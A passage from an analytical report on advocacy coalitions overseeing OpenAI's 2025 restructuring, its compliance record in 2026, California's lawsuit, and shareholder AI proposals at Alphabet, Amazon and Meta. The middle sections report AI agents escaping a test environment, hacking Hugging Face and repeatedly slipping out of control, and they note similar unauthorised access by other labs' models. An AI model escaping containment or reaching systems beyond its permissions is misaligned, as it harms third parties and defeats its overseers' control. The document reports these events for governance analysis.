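| Move the assets to independent charities | EyesOnOpenAI and Public Citizen | Refused | OpenAI's own nonprofit holds the shares |
| Dissolve the nonprofit | Public Citizen | Refused | It continues as the OpenAI Foundation |
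| Create a public expert board on AGI | Public Citizen | Refused | A panel will serve the Microsoft contract instead |
| Ban large conversions | Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Refused | The bill had lost its original text in April |
| Publish the operating agreement and profit forecasts | Signatories of the August open letter | Refused | OpenAI published neither |

The coalitions gained more on control than on money or disclosure. Investors could accept a safety veto that they expected the nonprofit to use rarely, but ending the profit caps was one of their central aims. The attorneys general could already read OpenAI's documents, so they had less reason to negotiate for OpenAI to publish them.

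The duty to the mission is the best sign that the coalitions influenced the terms. In May, Not For Private Gain (2025) had asked the states to make the PBC's certificate put a duty to the mission above all else, and a narrower version appeared in the certificate in October. The states' lawyers may have thought of it themselves, and the ChatGPT deaths gave them a separate reason to focus on safety. But the group had already explained the problem and proposed the remedy, so it probably deserves some of the credit.

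EyesOnOpenAI had more direct access but got less of what it wanted. It met Bonta in May 2025 and wrote to him again in June, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Its April petition had not explained who would supervise the company after the assets moved. By June, the coalition wanted a new, fully independent nonprofit, with directors chosen through an open process and authority to oversee OpenAI's commercial operations. This plan was more coherent, but it would have taken control away from every director who had to approve the deal, so Bonta could have imposed it only by winning in court.

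### Five verdicts on the same deal

Both attorneys general presented the outcome as a success. Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) claimed concessions on safety, the proper use of charitable assets and staying in California. The text supports the safety claim well, but the claim about assets is harder to assess because neither state published its analysis.

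OpenAI called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The claim is defensible because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints every director and can stop a release, while Anthropic's trust fills only four of seven board seats. But Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, while OpenAI's chief executive sits on its nonprofit's board.

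Not For Private Gain called the deal "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". These judgments are consistent because the deal gives the nonprofit far more power than OpenAI first proposed but far less than it had before.

EyesOnOpenAI's response was also mixed. The San Francisco Foundation reported that the coalition commended Bonta for listening and for showing commitment to enforcing directors' duties, but remained concerned about independence and the valuation. Its leaders were blunter with reporters. Judith Bell saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and Orson Aguilar said nothing suggested that the for-profit's influence over the nonprofit had meaningfully changed. The coalition may have been polite to Bonta because he was still the only official in California who could reopen the deal.

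Public Citizen rejected the deal in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, where Weissman asked the states to dissolve the nonprofit and give new charities its resources, including the $130 billion and the value of its control over the business. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

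Weissman argued that a passive nonprofit could be worse than none. Unhappy shareholders at an ordinary company can vote out the directors, but at OpenAI the nonprofit chooses them. If it always sides with management, its special powers and 26 percent stake protect management from everyone else. Not For Private Gain made a similar point in a footnote.

This is a real danger, but dissolving the nonprofit would have been a poor remedy for anyone worried about safety. Shareholders who replaced OpenAI's management would more likely have wanted higher profits than slower releases. The SSC's veto would also have disappeared with the nonprofit unless the states had given it to another body.

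## Checking compliance, November 2025 to December 2026

Once the restructuring was complete, most of the coalitions stopped arguing over whether the states should allow it and started checking whether OpenAI kept its promises. This was difficult because they had no right to see OpenAI's records, and some of the most important promises concern what directors take into account in private meetings. They relied for evidence on a rival's lawsuit, tax forms, state investigators and OpenAI's own announcements.

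### A ballot measure to undo the deal

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) still wanted to reverse the deal, and late in 2025 it filed a measure for California's November 2026 ballot. The measure would create a state board with the power to reverse a charitable research organisation's conversion, including any since January 1, 2024 (Ballotpedia, 2025). The board would oversee organisations with more than $1 billion in assets and a mission of research for the public good, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. Read literally, those criteria could have included large medical research institutes. An amended version, which the state summarised in February 2026, applied only to nonprofits that had converted or had moved charitable assets to a for-profit company.

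CANI needed 546,651 signatures by August 13. At the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature, that would have cost about $8.2 million. The campaign published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other rich people to pay. OpenAI had spent much of 2025 asking whether Musk was behind CANI. The public appeal suggested that CANI did not already have his money, but it also showed that CANI would have accepted it.

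The measure failed on August 14. Hackeling (2026), in *Initiative*, a notice to county election officials, gave the reason as too few signatures.

### What the Musk trial made public

Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland at the end of April 2026. For three weeks, people who ran OpenAI testified and lawyers put its internal records into evidence. For the rest of the year, the coalitions drew much of their material from the trial.

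Some of the records showed how much money OpenAI's leaders had in companies that did business with it. Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine such companies, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review. About $1.7 billion of this was in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was in talks to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo had shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the October 2025 agreements. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI partner.

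The review calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", but the size of the stakes doesn't show who approved the contracts or whether they were fair. A company can lawfully buy from a business that its chief executive partly owns if directors without a stake know about the conflict and approve a fair price. But because the nonprofit owns 26 percent of the PBC, it bears about $260 million of every $1 billion that OpenAI overpays, while any executive with shares in the supplier gains.

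The trial also produced the best evidence so far that the nonprofit uses its power. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified on May 12 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's requests for more information had also delayed other models and that the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript.

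Kolter's testimony is the kind of evidence that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had found missing when he called the nonprofit's control illusory. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the AI Now Institute, concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Kolter's testimony is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because a delayed release normally costs revenue.

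The public can't tell how much revenue the delays cost, because it still doesn't know which models Kolter meant, or when and for how long the SSC held them back. A three-day delay would cost almost nothing, but a three-month delay could cost billions. The SSC predates the agreements, so the delays may have happened before them.

Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argued that this revealed how OpenAI's leaders see the nonprofit. His answer to the narrow question about research was accurate, but he left out the function that the attorneys general had tried hardest to preserve, even though he chairs the board responsible for it.

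Musk lost his case against OpenAI on May 18, when nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported that he had three years to sue and that the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. DW reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

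The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's delay also doesn't count against the attorneys general, who act for the public. California law gives the state's attorney general ten years to bring many claims over charitable property, so he might still be able to sue over the 2019 transfer to the for-profit subsidiary until 2029.

### EyesOnOpenAI's letter to California

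On May 6, while the trial was still going on, EyesOnOpenAI announced a new letter to Attorney General Bonta. Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, had already asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The letter used evidence from the trial to argue that Bonta should answer that question.

According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition was concerned that OpenAI's leaders had judged possible structures partly by what they would personally gain, and that OpenAI might never have accounted properly for the nonprofit's assets. The coalition also wondered whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board, because of text messages Altman had exchanged with Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott.

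The text messages are the weakest of these. A company that has invested billions will have opinions about who should be a director, and Altman could ask for them without letting Microsoft choose. The concern about personal gain is better founded, given what the trial showed about outside stakes. But it is mainly a reason to check later contracts, and it doesn't prove that the October 2025 price was too low.

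The coalition asked Bonta to do two things:

- commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure that it received what it was owed before OpenAI sold shares to the public
- assess whether the Foundation's governance, and its compliance with the agreement, protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

The deadline in the first request makes sense. Before a public sale, any extra shares for the nonprofit would come at the expense of Microsoft, SoftBank, employees and other early holders, many of whom knew about the dispute when they invested. After a sale, they would also come at the expense of pension funds and small savers, from whom a state official would be much more reluctant to take shares. A stock market price would not replace the valuation either, because it would show what the nonprofit's 26 percent is worth but not what its old claim to profits above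 the caps would have been worth.

Bonta is not known to have ordered the valuation.

### The planned share sale and the letter to the SEC

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, and press reports later said the sale would happen in 2027 or sooner. EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the SEC about the sale, and Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, who runs the coalition member TechEquity, explained the letter in a Fortune commentary on July 22, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). They wanted the SEC to pause the sale or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks in its governance. The SEC, however, was proposing to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, and OpenAI's valuation could reach $1 trillion.

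They warned investors that the nonprofit must put its mission ahead of the share price and could still choose the board after selling its entire 26 percent stake. They also warned that a court might order the company to give the nonprofit more shares, because no independent appraiser had confirmed that the nonprofit got a fair price.

That last claim is slightly too strong. Delaware's financial adviser may well have judged the price fair, but an investor can't rely on conclusions that the state hasn't published.

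The SEC protects investors, not charities, so the coalition had to make its case in terms of investors' losses. It therefore warned shareholders about the nonprofit's power, even though it wants the nonprofit to be more powerful. The coalition could also benefit directly, because a prospectus that properly described these risks would have to explain the nonprofit's special shares, the SSC's approval right and perhaps the warrant, all of which outsiders had been asking about since 2025.

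The tactic has a danger that Aguilar and Bracy don't discuss. Investors who take the warning seriously may ask OpenAI to weaken the nonprofit before they buy, just as earlier investors pressed it to abolish the profit caps. Not For Private Gain addressed this more directly by asking OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the board, and the SSC's contractual rights, would survive the sale.

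Other officials were interested in the sale. The report card mentions a House Oversight Committee investigation and a letter from ten state attorneys general asking the SEC to look at Altman's business dealings. In June, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). There is no sign that EyesOnOpenAI prompted any of these efforts, and most of these officials were pursuing problems other than the nonprofit's independence.

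### The public-records request

EyesOnOpenAI also filed a public-records request with Bonta's office, which told the coalition that it was investigating OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy reported this without saying what the investigation was about.

The records request produced little information, perhaps unavoidably. California agencies can withhold investigative files, so they often cite an investigation to explain why they won't release anything. The reply did show that the state's scrutiny of OpenAI hadn't ended in October 2025. The coalition can't have learned much from it about the July hacking incident, since OpenAI had announced its role only the day before the commentary appeared. The investigation may have concerned the restructuring, ChatGPT's younger users or something else.

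### The Hugging Face incident and the September assessment

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

The incident tested the most important term in the agreements, under which the PBC's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI's staff had made many such decisions in the preceding weeks, including whether to keep testing after they noticed suspicious activity. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation but did not say whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier warning signs.

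Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September. By then, five people from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two of the nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, had taken over the group's work. They reviewed the agreements and gave each of 20 commitments a status.

| Status | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; the SSC can halt releases |
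| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; the SSC's contractual approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts on safety; enough staff and resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the annual report |

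Not For Private Gain presumed that OpenAI was complying with eight of the terms. It had no evidence of a breach, but it also had almost no way to find one. For example, nothing is public about how often OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general or what they discuss. Even among the five confirmed terms, the group knew that the SSC had used its power over releases only because Kolter had testified in somebody else's lawsuit.

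The group was fairly careful with its three accusations. It conceded that most directors are independent if the only test is whether they work for OpenAI, since Altman is the only director who does. But it objected that most of them have business ties to the company. Two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

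The accusation about staff is the strongest. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programmes but still had no chief executive, and outsiders could find no employee whose job was to help the SSC. The PBC may have lent the committee its own staff, which the agreements allow, but OpenAI could easily have said whether it did.

Showing that directors put money ahead of safety is harder. Not For Private Gain argued that the hack was foreseeable and that OpenAI had resumed testing three days after its agents crashed an internal server. These events are good evidence of carelessness, but the agreements restrict what the directors may consider, and engineers can make a bad decision that no director hears about. Proving a violation would take board minutes or testimony, which the group had no power to demand.

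The assessment also identified a way for the nonprofit to lose money while keeping its control intact. OpenAI had proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5 percent of their shares, but hadn't said where its own 5 percent would come from. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth close to $200 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $770 billion and the gift would be worth about $38 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner would be diluted and the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion. If the nonprofit gave up its own shares instead, it would lose the whole $38 billion and Microsoft would lose nothing.

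### Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board

When Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment, OpenAI had not yet appointed the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements required by late October. On September 9, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who had once worked there.

The group had asked for a director who knew about both overseeing the PBC and philanthropy, and Christiano fits that description well. But boards rarely find and vet a director in a few days, so the September assessment is unlikely to have caused the appointment. The states' deadline probably did, and the July incident gave OpenAI a reason to pick someone known for worrying about AI. The coalitions deserve some credit for the deadline, since they had complained about the overlapping boards throughout the negotiations.

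According to the report card, nine of the 11 directors also serve the PBC, and Christiano is one of the two who do not. The nine can outvote the other two on everything. Christiano would have more influence on the SSC, for which OpenAI listed only four members in 2025.

### The October report card

The report card appeared around the first anniversary of the agreements. EyesOnOpenAI can be identified as the publisher because the text refers to the coalition's May letter to Bonta as the publisher's own. The coalition grades OpenAI on subjects for which it considers the company responsible under the law and the California agreement, and gives a one-line verdict on each.

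The card's verdict on control and board governance was that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". This is fair, since the agreement asked for one more separate director and OpenAI supplied exactly one. Christiano joined about six weeks early, so the card is less fair when it describes the timing as last-minute and compares it to a public relations move.

The card's verdict on safety was that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and "dismantled safety teams since". Both parts need correcting. The first is based on OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the mission statement on that return omitted the word "safely", which every earlier return had included. But a summary on a tax form isn't the nonprofit's legal purpose. Not For Private Gain checked the same commitment and found no public change to the mission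 since the restructuring.

The card lists four teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. Two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, were gone by the end of 2024, before OpenAI's October 2025 deal. The other two are a better basis for concern. According to the card, OpenAI dissolved one of them, the Preparedness team, shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

A report card is easier to read than a legal assessment and more likely to reach reporters and legislators. But it mixes terms OpenAI agreed to with things the coalition dislikes. For example, the agreement doesn't forbid OpenAI to reorganise its safety teams, even if doing so may be unwise. Not For Private Gain's table is more useful to an official deciding which term to enforce.

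OpenAI is not known to have answered either document publicly. It addressed its response to the July incident to others, publishing technical reports, promising new safeguards, and writing to Governor Newsom in favour of stricter state rules, including independent audits. The report card's response was that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes how another group, The Midas Project, was meanwhile checking OpenAI's compliance with a state safety law.

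### The annual report

The PBC completed its first year under the agreements on October 28, 2026. It had not published an annual report on its mission by September, and none seems to have appeared by early December.

OpenAI may have an explanation, since the requirement to report annually could mean either within twelve months of the restructuring or after the first full year, and a company facing a state lawsuit has reason to review its report carefully. But Anthropic, which made no comparable agreement with any attorney general, has already published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026). It is organised around five goals that Anthropic chose, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely.

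OpenAI could easily write something similar without telling the coalitions anything they had asked for. Not For Private Gain tried to prevent this by listing eight topics in advance. It asked how OpenAI defines a safety and security decision, when the SSC had used its powers, what OpenAI had told the SSC about safety incidents, and whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. It also asked for specific numbers on staff and money, so that anyone could compare them from year to year.

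These are good requests, but OpenAI has no duty to grant them.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The defendants are OpenAI's public benefit corporation and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that is supposed to oversee it.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The unfair-competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure environments with constant monitoring, when it knew the environment was flawed and ignored signs that agents had escaped. The nuisance law lets the state act against a condition that endangers the public. Cities and counties in California have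 used it against makers of lead paint. Here the alleged hazard is OpenAI's testing, which could threaten anything connected to the internet.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also seeking civil penalties. The unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but up to $25 billion if it counted each of ten million customers who had read a misleading statement about safety. Any penalty against the Foundation could come out of the charitable assets that the penalty is meant to protect.

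OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but thought OpenAI's case was the most serious.

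The October 2025 agreement seems to matter little in this case, although one of its terms covers exactly this subject. The complaint's introduction does not mention the agreement, and neither of the two laws is about charities. To enforce that term, Bonta would have to prove what the directors had considered, whereas under the unfair-competition law he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. He may still use the agreement later.

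There is also no good evidence that the coalitions caused the lawsuit. EyesOnOpenAI had asked for a valuation and a review of the Foundation's independence, and the lawsuit seeks neither. Bonta's office had announced by early September that it was investigating the hack, and any state attorney general would have looked into an attack of that size. The coalitions may have helped a little by giving his office nearly two years of reasons to distrust OpenAI's assurances.

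### What consultation, litigation and investigation each revealed

According to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure was new to outsiders and came from a state investigation with the power to demand documents. OpenAI's advisory commission had talked to the company's senior researchers in 2025, but its task was to discuss philanthropy, and its report contains nothing comparable.

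| Source | What outsiders learned | What they still did not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's advisory commission, 2025 | What community groups wanted from its philanthropy | The nonprofit's stake and the investors' terms |
| The Musk trial | Leaders' stakes in other companies; two formal delays by the SSC | Which models the SSC delayed, and for how long |
| Tax return | "Safely" had disappeared from the mission statement | Why OpenAI removed it |
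| Public-records request | California was investigating OpenAI | What the investigation was about |
| Draft filing for the share sale | Nothing, because it is confidential | How OpenAI describes the nonprofit's powers to investors |
| OpenAI's incident reports | How the agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face | What the SSC knew beforehand |
| California's complaint | More than 80 losses of control | The details of most of them |

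This comparison is partly unfair to consultation, because nobody asked the commissioners to investigate the company, and a trial is a very poor way to learn what a rural library needs. But OpenAI had offered consultation to people who were asking about control and money, and they learned far more about those subjects from three weeks of testimony than from several months of meetings.

The coalitions could not have planned on that testimony. Musk paid for the case, and his lawyers asked questions that would help him. They had no particular reason to press for the SSC's contract with the PBC or the agreement on staff and resources, both of which were still secret in September. Now that the judge has dismissed his claims, the case will probably produce no more evidence unless he wins an appeal.

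Legal power did not guarantee answers either. Bonta complained that OpenAI had responded to his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. In 2025 the coalitions had relied, as a fallback, on the attorneys general being able to see information that the coalitions could not. If Bonta's description is accurate, that fallback was weaker than it seemed.

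On the day Bonta sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. They will have far better access than any coalition has had, on terms that OpenAI sets. But their assessments cover only the technology, so outsiders will still have to wait for the annual report to find out whether the SSC has any staff.

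## Shareholder coalitions at listed AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The coalitions around OpenAI had to rely on two attorneys general because they had no rights in the company. At a listed company, anyone who buys a few thousand dollars of stock gets some rights, including the right to put a question to every other shareholder. Since 2023, religious investors, union funds and activist investment firms have used that right to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft how they govern AI. No AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta has won a majority, and the SEC now wants to abolish the rule these votes depend on.

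### How a shareholder proposal works

The SEC introduced what is now Rule 14a-8 in 1942, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (2026). The rule makes a company print a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, the document sent to all shareholders before the annual meeting. Shareholders can file if they have held $25,000 of stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Each filer gets one proposal of up to 500 words. The company pays to distribute it, which matters because few nonprofits could afford to reach Alphabet's shareholders on their own.

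Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory because state law gives boards the job of running companies. A proposal that ordered the board to act would often be improper, so filers make requests instead, most often for a report. The board can lawfully ignore a proposal even if it passes.

A company can leave a shareholder proposal out of its proxy statement on several grounds, such as that the proposal concerns ordinary business or that the company has already done what it asks. The company must notify the filer and the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, as Baker Botts' *SEC to defer to companies excluding most Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposals* explains. For decades companies also asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, which stated that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out.

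The SEC withdrew in stages from reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. In February 2025 its staff made it easier to exclude proposals on social issues. In November the staff stopped answering nearly all requests for no-action letters, and it stopped answering the rest on August 14, 2026, according to *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and Pustulka, 2026).

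On September 16 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own governing documents. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and forces it to judge questions of state law that others should decide. The second argument was much weaker by then, because SEC staff had stopped giving opinions on those questions a month earlier. The comment period ran for 60 days after official publication, so it ended in mid-November at the earliest. The commissioners would then have to vote again to adopt the change.

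Companies did not rush to exclude proposals in 2026. IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee as regulator ends involvement* (2026) cites a Reuters count in which 66 percent of known proposals had reached a ballot by mid-June, up from 59 percent a year earlier.

Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote.

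A filer whose proposal is excluded can still sue. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) describes a case in which a federal court ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to print a proposal it had excluded. But shareholders brought only six lawsuits over the season's exclusions. Suing costs far more than writing to the SEC did, and winning in court only secures an advisory vote that the filer will probably lose.

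### Who files, and how the votes went

Alphabet's investors voted on ten shareholder proposals in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a review of the ballot by a financial-data company, attributes six to faith-based, labour-linked and values-based investors. These investors included Mercy Investment Services, which invests for Catholic sisters, SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, and the responsible-investment firm Trillium. Conservative groups filed the other four. Five of the ten proposals dealt with AI or the data centres that run it.

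| Request to Alphabet, 2026 | Lead filer | Votes in favour | Estimate without ten-vote shares | Board's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 38% | Existing AI and data rules cover it |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 29% | Alphabet's AI Principles already reduce the risk |
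| More disclosure on climate goals, given data centres' demand for power | Trillium | 7.3% | 23% | Existing environmental reports cover it |
| Put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | 11% | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee |
| Report on AI's use of water | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 5% | Sustainability reports cover it |

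The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, had the most success. It wanted to know whether Alphabet had obtained its training data improperly, which also interests privacy advocates and publishers. As with the petition against OpenAI's conversion, people who agree on little else could support the same narrow request.

The same proposal received 10.2 percent at Meta. The year's highest vote for any AI proposal at the three companies was 18.4 percent at Amazon, for a report on how it will meet its climate commitments as AI uses more electricity. In Insurance Journal (2026), Trillium's Andrea Ranger argued that the companies risked undermining those commitments in the AI race. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all replied that they already disclosed enough about climate. They do publish long environmental reports, but the filers had asked how the companies would reach their targets,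 which a report on last year's emissions doesn't explain.

At the other extreme, a proposal for a worker-oriented AI council at Amazon got 0.001 percent of the vote. Even very unpopular proposals usually get more than that, so it probably wasn't on the voting form most shareholders used.

Glass Lewis calculates that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026. In early votes, Arjuna Capital, a responsible-investment firm, won about 21 percent support at Microsoft in December 2023 for a report on AI-generated misinformation, and between 16 and 18 percent at Alphabet and Meta the next year. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, won about 37 percent at Apple for a report on the company's use of AI.

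One of the strongest results came at Microsoft in December 2024, when the National Legal and Policy Center's request for a report on AI training data won about 36 percent of the vote. Microsoft has no controlling owner, so there is no need to adjust that figure for founders' shares.

Glass Lewis thinks investors now want a proposal to identify a clear problem and a sensible remedy. That may explain the weak vote for changing Alphabet's audit committee, which already had plenty to do. It is a weaker explanation for the vote on the misinformation proposal, because the risk had hardly become less clear since 2024. A general retreat by investors probably matters more. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that shareholders across the market submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, and that only about 7 percent of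 those that went to a vote won a majority.

### What the founders' votes hide

Alphabet has ordinary shares with one vote each, shares with no vote, and Class B shares with ten votes each. Insiders hold almost all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9 percent of the company's shares but carry 58.9 percent of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin alone control 52.7 percent of the votes, so any proposal they both oppose will fail.

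Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, but the totals allow a rough estimate of how shareholders outside Class B voted. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the training-data proposal, of which 1.51 billion were in favour. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes were cast against it, about 38 percent of the remaining 4.01 billion votes were in favour.

The estimate depends on what is assumed about how Class B holders voted. If Page and Brin voted against the proposal but the remaining Class B holders voted like everyone else, support among shareholders other than the two founders was about 31 percent. The true figure is probably nearer 38 percent, since other insiders rarely vote against their own board. A very similar request at Microsoft received 36 percent, which also suggests the estimate is about right.

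Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8 percent of the voting power at Meta, and Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that holders of just over 92 percent took part. The training-data proposal received 10.2 percent of the vote, or roughly 30 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders, assuming Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it.

Without the founders' shares, support for the AI proposals would have been considerably higher, but still short of a majority. The founders' shares did block a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote. It received 31.1 percent of the vote, or an estimated 96 percent excluding Class B shares, but the other shareholders cannot pass it without the founders.

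The founders' votes can also keep a proposal off future ballots. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may refuse a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if it got less than 15 percent the second time. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* wrongly predicts that the training-data and climate proposals will qualify for 2027. Both went to a vote in 2025 and 2026, and both fell short of 15 percent. To reach 15 percent at Alphabet against the founders' votes, a proposal needs almost half of the other votes. After a third vote, the threshold rises to 25 percent, which requires more than three quarters of the other votes. Amazon's climate proposal got 20.1 percent in 2025 and 18.4 percent in 2026, so it can return if the rule survives.

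### Talks instead of votes

Many filers hope to avoid a vote by withdrawing their proposal once the company offers to do part of what they asked. In 2021, faith-based investors asked Microsoft to examine how governments used its technology. They withdrew their proposal after Microsoft agreed to pay for an independent human-rights review of its sales to law enforcement and immigration agencies. A law firm published the findings in 2023. An outside review of such a sensitive business is more than most filers get from a 20 percent vote.

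The weakness of such deals is that the public often can't see them. Filers withdrew three of the 12 proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025, and may have either won concessions or given up.

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks large companies on their social and environmental record, has run a coalition on ethical AI since 2022. Its members are civil society groups and investors that manage trillions of dollars, including Candriam, Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management. The investors write to technology companies and meet them, and the civil society groups contribute expertise. The coalition first asked companies to publish principles for ethical AI, then asked for evidence that they apply them.

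In 2023 only about a quarter of the 200 technology companies that the Alliance assessed had published such principles, so investors could ask the rest to do so. But the request had little effect at the largest AI developers. Google had already published its principles in 2018, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Investors can persuade a company to publish principles through patient talks, but the company can still change them whenever it likes.

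Investors' leverage in private talks depends on the threat of a vote. A company has little reason to bargain for a proposal's withdrawal if it can exclude the proposal without asking the SEC first. The end of SEC review therefore weakens investors who never intended to take a proposal to a vote, and rescinding the rule would weaken them much more.

### Do advisory votes change what companies do?

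The best evidence that shareholder proposals sometimes change what boards do comes from proposals that won majorities. The accounting researchers Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and Stephen Stubben studied 620 such proposals, all advisory, from 1997 to 2004. By the end of that period, boards were carrying out more than 40 percent of them. Outside directors who carried them out were also less likely to lose their seats. But AI proposals haven't won majorities, and directors at Alphabet and Meta can't lose their seats while the founders support them.

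Private engagement has a lower success rate but doesn't need a majority. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined more than 2,000 attempts by one large investor to change American companies' environmental, social or governance practices between 1999 and 2009. About 18 percent succeeded, though some of those companies might have made the change anyway.

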